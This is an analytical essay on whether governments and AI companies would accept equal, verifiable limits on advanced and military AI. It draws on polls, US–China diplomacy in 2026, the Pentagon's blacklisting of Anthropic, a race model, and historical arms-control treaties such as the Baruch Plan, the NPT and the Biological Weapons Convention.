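Citizens give up as little by saying yes to a pollster as governments do by voting yes in the General Assembly. Politis' *Δημοσκόπηση Politico* (2026) reports on a February poll in five Western countries, in which most people in Britain, France, Germany and Canada wanted to spend more on defence. Support fell sharply once the question mentioned higher taxes, more debt or cuts to other services. Support for a weapons treaty might shrink too if the question mentioned closing a factory or admitting foreign inspectors.

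People's beliefs about rivals matter at least as much. Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw great risks in AI to oppose its military use, but these people were slightly more supportive of it. They may think that such a dangerous technology must not be left to the enemy, the same reasoning that creates the security dilemma between states. Or they may be people who think AI is important, for good and ill. We can't tell from a single survey which explanation is right.

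German opinion changed in the same way when Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made the threat real. Most Germans had for years wanted American nuclear weapons gone, but in June 2022, four months after the invasion, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 52 per cent wanted them to stay. The governments of Finland, Poland and the Baltic states changed their positions on landmines in a similar way.

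None of these polls measured whether people would accept a limit on their own country if inspectors confirmed that its rivals were keeping the same limit, which is the question that matters most for the popular claim. Opinion on unilateral restraint, or on a weapon in the abstract, is only a rough substitute.

### Asking people who may be afraid to answer

People in closed societies may also hide their views from pollsters. Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub tested this in Russia in 2022. They asked some people directly whether they supported the war in Ukraine, and 68 per cent said yes. They gave others a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so that nobody had to reveal a view on any one of them. Half of these people saw a list that included support for the war, and half saw the same list without it. If people with the longer list agree with 2.0 statements on average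 and the rest agree with 1.5, the estimate is that about 50 per cent support the war. The actual estimate was 53 per cent.

Fear probably had less effect on the answers of the 58 per cent of Russians who opposed autonomous weapons in 2020, since few would have known that their government had a position on the subject. The same may be true in China, where foreign surveys need official approval. But a sincere answer can reflect years of state television, and could change quickly if the government began a campaign in favour of these weapons.

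### How far nations and their rulers come apart

Rulers and citizens differ most where one person's survival is at stake. Most North Koreans would gain from a deal that exchanged the bomb for trade, but the Kim family might lose everything. Russia, Belarus and North Korea, which most specialists would class as personalist regimes, were three of the five states that voted against the autonomous weapons resolution in October 2026. CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* notes that many dictatorships are now becoming personalist, so the problem may grow.

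But personalist rule doesn't explain most of the voting. The other two opponents, the United States and Israel, hold competitive elections, and none of the world's other personalist regimes, such as those in Eritrea and Tajikistan, voted no. Those regimes have little prospect of leading in the technology, so they had little to lose.

Citizens and governments are much closer in their fear of rivals. Both want limits in principle, and both become less keen when they think an enemy will not keep to them. Such a public is closer to a security-seeking state than to a peaceful nation held captive by its rulers or a crowd demanding dominance. Unlike a state, though, it rarely thinks about the subject.

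That indifference gives leaders a good deal of freedom. The United States changed its vote on autonomous weapons within a year, and few American voters are likely to have noticed. A president who wanted to sign a treaty would probably meet little public resistance at first, though opponents could create some by warning that China or Russia would cheat. The president would probably lose almost no votes by refusing to sign.

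## Which governments and companies seek the lead in advanced AI, and what would they sign?

Donald Trump could probably sign an AI treaty without losing many votes, but he has given little sign of wanting one. On 19 November 2026 he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," according to News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the name Trump has ordered the American government to use for all AI. The next day, in Washington, he told reporters that he and Xi Jinping, China's leader, would set up "joint guardrails" for AI.

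The two statements are consistent if Trump objects to rules that other countries would help write but objects less to rules he makes with Xi. Most of the evidence from 2026 supports that reading.

### The American aim

Dominance in AI has been official American policy since January 2025, when Trump, in his first week back in office, signed an order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". That July his administration published a plan to cut red tape and secure American dominance in AI (Cairns, 2025, *China pitches global AI governance group as the US goes it alone*). In a message printed with the plan, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

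This doesn't settle whether the United States seeks dominance, meaning a lead big enough to impose its will on others. Much of the plan is commercial, and its main aim abroad is to get allies to buy American chips and models. A company can dominate a market without controlling its customers, but a country that ran its hospitals and army on American AI would find it hard to defy Washington, which already bars the sale of the best American chips to China.

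The United States also sought a lead in AI under Joe Biden, whose administration imposed the first sweeping controls on chip sales to China in 2022. But Biden was more willing than Trump to agree on common rules. His officials held a round of AI talks with China in Geneva in 2024, and that November he and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, under Trump, the United States voted against the General Assembly text that demanded human control over nuclear command, though American officials had other reasons to oppose it.

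Fear of China and a wish for power both fit this record. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said on 20 November, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), which cited CBS News. A government that believes there can be only one winner will see a rival's progress as a threat, so it would follow the same policy whether it was driven by fear or ambition. This administration fairly clearly wants a lasting lead. It is much less clear whether it would still want one if inspectors could confirm that China had stopped, because nobody has made that offer. Trump's officials also disagree. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has favoured modest, voluntary guardrails, according to Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

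### The vote on the UN panel

In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on how to govern the technology. The panel's 40 members assess existing research and write an annual report, but they cannot regulate anything.

The United States insisted on a recorded vote when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026. The Assembly approved them by 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members cast no vote, so there was less enthusiasm than the margin suggests.

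The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should keep to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The objection would be reasonable against a regulator, but it is hard to see how an annual report could stifle a technology. One could defend the vote as an attempt to prevent a future regulator, since UN bodies sometimes acquire new tasks. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which also only assesses research, helped lead to binding agreements.

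Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted for the panel, Newsday reported. This put Russia and the United States on opposite sides, although they vote together against rules on autonomous weapons. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained over the member Russia nominated, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

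The Trump administration has also refused limits proposed by Anthropic, an American company. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Pentagon officials said they had no wish to do either but would not let a supplier set the terms. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a firm out of defence contracts.

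Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 9 March it asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the Pentagon's determination under a 2018 law on buying secure technology (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic in the other case. She wrote that invoking national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger.

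But on 25 September the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

The United States punished Anthropic for asking for limits on autonomous weapons, but the dispute was largely about who decides. The punishment is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems that the country would refuse to limit these weapons. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that the main issue was trust and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". A general could sensibly worry that a supplier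 might object to an operation halfway through a war, and still think that Congress, or a treaty, should restrict the weapons.

The Pentagon's response is harder to defend. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, pointed out that a government that does not trust a product can stop buying it. The Pentagon instead chose a penalty that could deter other suppliers from asking for limits, so a wish for freedom of action explains that choice better than fear of one company does.

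Justice Department lawyers argued in court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If the Pentagon can't check a model that an American company is trying to sell it, foreign inspectors verifying a treaty will find it even harder to check one that a rival government wants to hide.

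### The Chinese aim

China announced in 2017 that it aimed to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Cairns cites an estimate that Chinese state venture funds put $209 billion into AI-related businesses between 2013 and 2023. Private American investment in AI was still about 12 times China's in 2024, at $109.1 billion against $9.3 billion.

Chinese leaders describe their aims abroad differently than Trump does. Days after the American plan came out in 2025, the premier, Li Qiang, presented a global action plan for governing AI and proposed an international body for cooperation on AI. He complained that a few countries and companies held the key resources, and warned that monopoly and restrictions would make AI "an exclusive game". In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

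These proposals do well on two tests of a just law, sharing benefits and giving weaker states a say, but they are much vaguer about limits and verification. At the General Assembly in February, China asked the scientific panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for poorer countries, as a "core issue". It has not publicly offered to open its own AI companies to foreign inspectors. It also abstained from a vote on autonomous weapons in October and declined in Spain to sign the voluntary principles on military AI.

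Grievance explains some of this. China believes, correctly, that the United States is using chip controls to hold it back, and a law that bound both countries while leaving those controls in place would look to Beijing much like the unequal treaties of the nineteenth century. But any country that is behind benefits from openness, whatever its history, and China is less open where it is ahead. It processes most of the world's rare earths, metals used in motors and weapons, and in 2025 it restricted their export. Li's complaint about restrictions is therefore better read as a defence of China's interests than as a principle.

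Chinese leaders may also genuinely fear the technology. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's remarks on human control reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain AI. Outsiders can judge Chinese motives even less confidently than American ones, because Chinese officials seldom disagree in public. China would probably sign a law that gave it access to technology and left its companies uninspected. No one knows whether it would sign a law that applied equally to all countries and required inspections, and the United States has not tried to find out.

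### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. The table shows the results and how firmly the governments recorded them. The last row covers nuclear weapons for comparison.

| Meeting | What they agreed | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To hold government talks on AI | A Chinese foreign ministry briefing |
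| Washington, September | A regular AI dialogue, and a channel for AI incidents | Lists of outcomes that each government published |
| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump's remarks to reporters |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans to take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's television interview |
| Shenzhen, November, with Vladimir Putin | A nuclear war must never be fought, and the three will discuss reducing nuclear risks | A joint declaration |

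In May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called China and the United States "leading AI powers" that needed to work together, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that both claimed "stability" but meant different things by it.

Before the September summit, lawmakers and AI industry leaders urged Trump to seek a safety framework. On the morning Xi arrived at the White House, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was also China's position and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Justice Department). A little later, standing beside Trump, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

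The governments did set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits at the summit, and they agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported these terms from the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives nearly the same ones. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, but the Chinese list calls it AI throughout. More seriously, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that neither government explained which incidents would call for using the channel or what each would tell the other. Aalok Mehta, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said a hotline's value would depend on who staffed it and how much each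 government cared about it.

On 10 November, Bessent said the two governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later in Shenzhen, Xi again asked for communication on safety risks and for human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

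On 20 November, Trump said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super," and said that he and Xi would therefore do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Even so, this was a change from September. Trump was under pressure at home after a series of technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

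Bessent described the military understanding the same day, saying both leaders agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included it. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The leaders could have put it in writing, as they did for nuclear weapons that same week.

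### Limits, or a managed race?

The military understanding would rule out very little. A general could order an offensive, let thousands of drones choose their own targets, and still comply, because a human was involved in launching it. But the understanding might prevent a machine from starting a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

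Andrew Kydd's work on reassurance suggests that a first step shows a state is peaceful only if a hostile state would be reluctant to take it. A hotline requires neither side to give up anything it wants, since even a government determined to win the race would like to avoid an accidental war. The September agreement therefore reveals little about either side's aims.

But the United States also acted to keep its lead over China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, to stop Chinese firms renting abroad what they can't buy. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. Cui Fan,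 a professor of trade in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage risks together while it kept its advantage.

Cui's description fits the American record well. China seems to want the same joint management without the American advantage, so neither country has asked the other to stop or slow down. The exchange of testing methods is the most promising item. No treaty could limit what a model is able to do until both sides can measure it, so shared tests would help prepare for a real limit, even if the officials who share them only want a safer race.

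Any limits that followed would come from two governments, as Trump's phrase "the two of us" suggests, and the other 191 UN members would have no say. A bilateral deal could still greatly reduce the danger, but it would not be a just law unless other states could join it on equal terms.

### Governments that can't expect to lead

Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Russia has since fallen far behind the United States and China in advanced models, though not in drones. It voted for the UN's scientific panel on AI and against negotiating on autonomous weapons. The simplest explanation is that Russia favours international oversight of technologies in which it is weak and opposes it for those in which it is strong. Wounded pride may also play a part, but self-interest alone would be reason to vote this way.

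The European Union has done more than any other major power to bind itself. Its AI Act of 2024 places legal duties on companies that sell AI in its market, including the makers of the most capable models, wherever they are based. Europe has few leading AI companies, so the heaviest duties fall mostly on foreign ones. The EU seems to have acted mainly out of fear of harm and of depending on American technology, but it also has a commercial motive, since companies elsewhere often adopt European rules. The Act exempts military and national security uses, which leaves open whether European governments would accept limits on AI in their own armies.

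Several middle-sized powers have chosen to join the leader, the United States. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration (text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026) with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories agreed to protect the technologies behind AI from theft or acquisition by "hostile actors", but none promised to limit its own AI. They also proposed working groups on subjects such as "pro-innovation policy frameworks". The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* reports the agreement in the context of growing competition with China.

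Three of the nine, Australia, Israel and South Korea, had joined a European statement in February that welcomed the UN scientific panel. They evidently saw no conflict between supporting the panel and joining an American group, and so far there is none, because neither has asked them to give anything up.

**India** is probably motivated by both profit and fear of China. It has joined a technology club that excludes China, although it has long complained about clubs that excluded India. It gains access to chips and investment from the United States while staying on good terms with developing countries that want a global framework.

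The **Gulf states** have money and energy but few AI companies of their own. The United Arab Emirates appointed an AI minister in 2017, opened a university for AI, and agreed with the United States in 2025 to host a vast campus of data centres, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). The Emirates probably want profit, influence and continued American protection. They could hardly sign a treaty that Washington opposed without risking their supply of chips. Even their present arrangement looks insecure, because Trump said five days after the signing that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad.

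### What company leaders say about a lead

Several heads of AI companies have argued that the world is safest if democracies develop advanced AI first. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage, perhaps only a temporary one, by securing its chips and delaying its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that supported it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that if democracies alone stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. He argued that denying those countries chips for a few years would give democracies time to build AI more carefully.

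Sam Altman of OpenAI has moved away from supporting binding limits as the race has sped up. In May 2023 he and two colleagues wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect systems. A year later he argued in the Washington Post that the choice was between an AI future led by America and its allies and an authoritarian one. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous for American leadership.

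In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war. Now Meta's chief AI officer, he wrote in an essay published on 22 November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. VOA reported that he asked AI researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and went further, saying that Congress should pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

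Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind came closest to naming terms. In January 2026 an interviewer at Davos asked him whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too, and he said he thought so. A security-seeking state would have the same preferences. But the condition is so demanding that he gave up nothing by agreeing to it.

### Does a lead make the leader safer?

The best argument for a democratic lead starts from the fact that an agreement would be hard to check. If nobody can verify that China has stopped, the United States must either seek the lead or trust China. Elected leaders can lose office and courts can rule against them, whereas the Communist Party could use superior AI to make its rule permanent. A developer with a comfortable lead also has time to pause and test a dangerous model, while one only a month ahead of its rival does not.

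*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models two teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the higher capability minus *s* wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers its rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

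Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and both teams know it. The other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then roughly what it can expect from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It will hold back as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

So the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If the lead widens to 0.4 and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 20 per cent, which supports Amodei's argument for a buffer.

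But the model also supports the main objection. Suppose the measures that widened the lead, such as chip controls, made the rival more hostile and raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader can then maintain a safety level of only 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, worse than before it pulled ahead. The numbers are invented, and real governments can't measure their lead this precisely, so we can't use the model to judge whether American chip controls have helped. It does show that a defence of the controls on safety grounds has to account for the hostility they cause.

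In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Wang himself argued that a state which saw a rival about to gain AI dominance would probably sabotage the rival's projects, by cyberattack or even by bombing its data centres. A leader might then be most at risk just before it won. Critics doubt that governments could see a breakthrough coming in time, but a government that wrongly thought it saw one might attack anyway.

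American companies may also use up their lead over China by racing each other. Even with a two-year lead, OpenAI would have little time to be careful if Anthropic were two months behind it. Amodei has said that without Chinese competition he and Hassabis could work things out. They would probably need a law to hold other companies to their agreement, but the federal government opposes anything that might "stifle" AI.

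The argument for a democratic lead in AI has also weakened. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for trying to rule out mass surveillance of Americans, one of the abuses that such a lead is supposed to prevent. A judge's ruling against the government supports the argument, since such a ruling would be much less likely in China, but a higher court has since upheld the other designation.

### Why the companies race

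Profit is an obvious motive for companies, though it can't be the only one. A lead brings customers and investors, and talk of beating China helps to keep regulators away. But Anthropic gave up defence contracts to keep two limits on the use of its models, which suggests its commitment to them was sincere. Those limits covered only what customers may do with Claude. Neither Anthropic nor its main rivals have offered to stop building more capable models while the others continue.

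Fear and a belief in one's own special role fit the history at least as well. In 2017 OpenAI's founders wrote to Elon Musk, then one of their backers, that they shared his worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI is AI that matches humans in every area). Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic because they thought they could build AI more safely. Both groups decided that a dangerous technology was coming and would be better in their hands, and both joined the race to build it.

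Company leaders reason much like governments that want a lead for safety, and their argument has the same weakness, which is that rivals believe it about themselves. The leaders may be entirely sincere, but no one can tell how much of their conviction would survive if it were bad for business, because the safest path they describe has so far nearly always kept their own company in front.

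## Have dominant powers ever accepted equal limits, and on what terms?

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a bigger lead than any government or company has in AI today. In 1946 it offered to put the bomb under international control, but the talks failed. Leading states have accepted limits on several other weapons, and some of those limits were equal.

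| Case | Who led | What the leader gave up | Same rule for all? | How others checked | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaty, 1922 | Britain | Its margin over the American navy | For Britain and the United States, but not Japan, France or Italy | Spies and newspapers | Until Japan left in 1936 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States | Nothing, as the talks failed | Only at the end of a long transition | International ownership of dangerous plants | Never began |
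| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | United States and Soviet Union | No weapons | No | Inspectors, mainly in states without the bomb | Mostly |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | United States | Its whole biological arsenal | Yes | No inspectors | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Soviet Union | 1,846 missiles, against 846 American ones | Yes, for two states | Inspectors and satellites | Until 2019 |
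| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Russia and the United States | Nearly all of the world's declared stocks | Almost | Inspectors | Mostly |
| South Africa, 1989–91 | South Africa, in its region | Six bombs | No, it joined the 1968 treaty | Inspectors, afterwards | Yes |

### The American plan of 1946

In January 1946 the American secretary of state set up a committee on atomic energy under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company. Their advisers, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote most of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. They rejected a simple ban on atomic weapons because they thought inspectors could not stop a government that owned nuclear plants from using them to make bombs.

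The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, and run every plant that could easily make bomb material. Countries could still run safer facilities, such as power stations, under licence. Cheating would then be fairly easy to recognise, because any enrichment plant outside the authority's control would be illegal, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would be alerted and would still have plants on theirs.

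Part of the design rested on a mistake. The advisers hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in a different isotope that would make it useless for bombs (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). Other scientists objected as soon as the plan became public, and the idea never worked as hoped.

The transition was a harder problem. Goldschmidt, a scientific adviser to the French delegation in the talks that followed, writes in *A forerunner of the NPT?* that the United States would hand over its knowledge first, then its plants and bomb material, and finally its weapons laboratories and bombs. But the authority's first job would be to survey the world's uranium, so foreigners would be working inside the Soviet Union long before the Americans gave up their last bomb. The advisers assured their own government that if the plan broke down on the way, "we shall be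 in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons" (Atomic Archive, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*), an advantage Soviet officials could also foresee.

### What Baruch changed

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's proposals, and he changed the plan to leave more of the mining and refining to private companies and make enforcement much tougher.

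In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Bernard Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such punishment, so Baruch wanted to abolish the veto in atomic matters. The United States would have lost its veto too, but the Soviet Union needed one much more, because nine of the other eleven members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission leaned towards the United States. The Soviet Union had made the veto a condition of joining the UN.

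Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the clause was not worth fighting over, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's permission. Baruch had told the American public so often that the veto mattered that he had little room to compromise on it.

Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, criticised the order of the steps. He said the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic progress and of its uranium supplies, and Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early survey as central to Baruch's plan, but Oppenheimer's group had already put it first, so although Baruch made the plan harder to accept, he did not create its main problem.

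### The Soviet answer

Five days after Baruch's speech the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would have had to disarm with no way of checking whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. The Soviet Union was building one, under a crash programme Stalin had ordered in August 1945.

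Each side had some reason to think the other was after dominance. Gromyko told the UN Security Council in February 1947 that the American proposals were one-sided and sought a monopoly for one country, according to the *Security Council Official Records* (1947). American officials were reducing their conventional forces, and a ban without inspection looked to them like an attempt to remove the only weapon holding back the large Soviet armies in Europe.

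The Soviet position then softened, on paper. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes a cable of November 1946 in which Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control. Two days later, Stalin agreed to propose permanent inspection bodies. The commission nonetheless adopted the American principles on 30 December, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The principles went no further because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council.

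In June 1947 Gromyko proposed that governments keep their nuclear plants but let inspectors from an international commission regularly visit mines and plants and investigate suspected violations. Goldschmidt told his colleagues in Paris at the time that the proposal was a concession, and later thought it very similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Western experts had become convinced that such plants were too dangerous to leave in national hands, and the proposal failed. In May 1948, after more than 200 meetings, the UN Atomic Energy Commission reported that it had reached an impasse.

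Goldschmidt believed that a treaty like this could have slowed the arms race considerably or even prevented it. The timing was good because the United States had only about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946, so it could not have hidden a significant number. Once a country has thousands, nobody can be sure that it has declared them all.

Zaidi and Dafoe think there were too many obstacles for better diplomacy to have succeeded. Many American officials expected their atomic monopoly to last for years and to give them power over other countries. Few of them knew how small the arsenal was. One military plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when there were about seven. By the middle of that year both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would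 not give up atomic weapons". His account is plausible, and the motive could have been fear as well as ambition. Nobody managed to design an equal law that would have kept both governments safe during the transition, so neither government turned one down.

### The unequal bargain that lasted

Twenty years later the two superpowers agreed on a rule that did not require either of them to give up warheads. Both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, especially West Germany, and in August 1967 they presented identical drafts of what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without the bomb could not make the superpowers disarm, but they obtained a promise of disarmament negotiations, a review every five years and an initial term of 25 years. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, so states without the bomb could no longer threaten to let it lapse. In return they received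 new promises, including a treaty to ban nuclear tests.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done well at its main task of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Only three of today's nine nuclear-armed states got their weapons after it came into force in 1970, according to AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. The treaty has been less successful at bringing about disarmament. The world's stock of warheads has fallen by more than four fifths since the mid-1980s, but mostly because Washington and Moscow agreed on cuts between themselves. The last of those agreements, New START, expired in February 2026.

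The latest NPT review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed text, the third failure in a row. The immediate cause was a sentence saying that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the United States insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it, and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which had been under international inspection. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text forward because there was no consensus.

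The five recognised nuclear powers quarrelled throughout the conference about each other's arsenals and nuclear testing, but they worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the passages that disappeared or became weaker. The first draft said that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean keeping the weapons indefinitely, criticised the expansion of arsenals, called for a successor to New START and mentioned human control over nuclear weapons. The final draft had none of this, though supporters of the test ban kept a passage urging the nuclear powers to ratify the ban.

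Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure to the Iran war and the five nuclear powers' resistance to serious disarmament talks. The war was probably more important. Ireland, speaking for six countries that press for disarmament, complained that the nuclear powers had been inflexible, but said many states without the bomb had shown considerable flexibility. In the two earlier failures, the United States objected in 2015 to a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia objected in 2022 to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. Each time, a regional dispute prevented agreement, while most states were still prepared to tolerate an unequal treaty.

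### Biological weapons: an equal ban that nobody could check

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. The army had been developing them since the Second World War. His advisers thought germs were too slow and unpredictable to be of much use in battle, and that nuclear weapons would deter a biological attack well enough. They also worried that if the United States showed germ weapons worked, poor countries would build their own. Giving up germ weapons therefore protected the American lead in more expensive weapons.

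Nixon was also under pressure at home. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas test, and critics were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, lobbied the White House for a ban.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 applied the same ban to all its parties. A party that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the other permanent members had a veto. Trager (2022) explains in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that governments thought biological weapons less effective on the battlefield than chemical ones, so monitoring seemed less essential.

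The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in weapons. Part of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, told Britain about the programme in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992.

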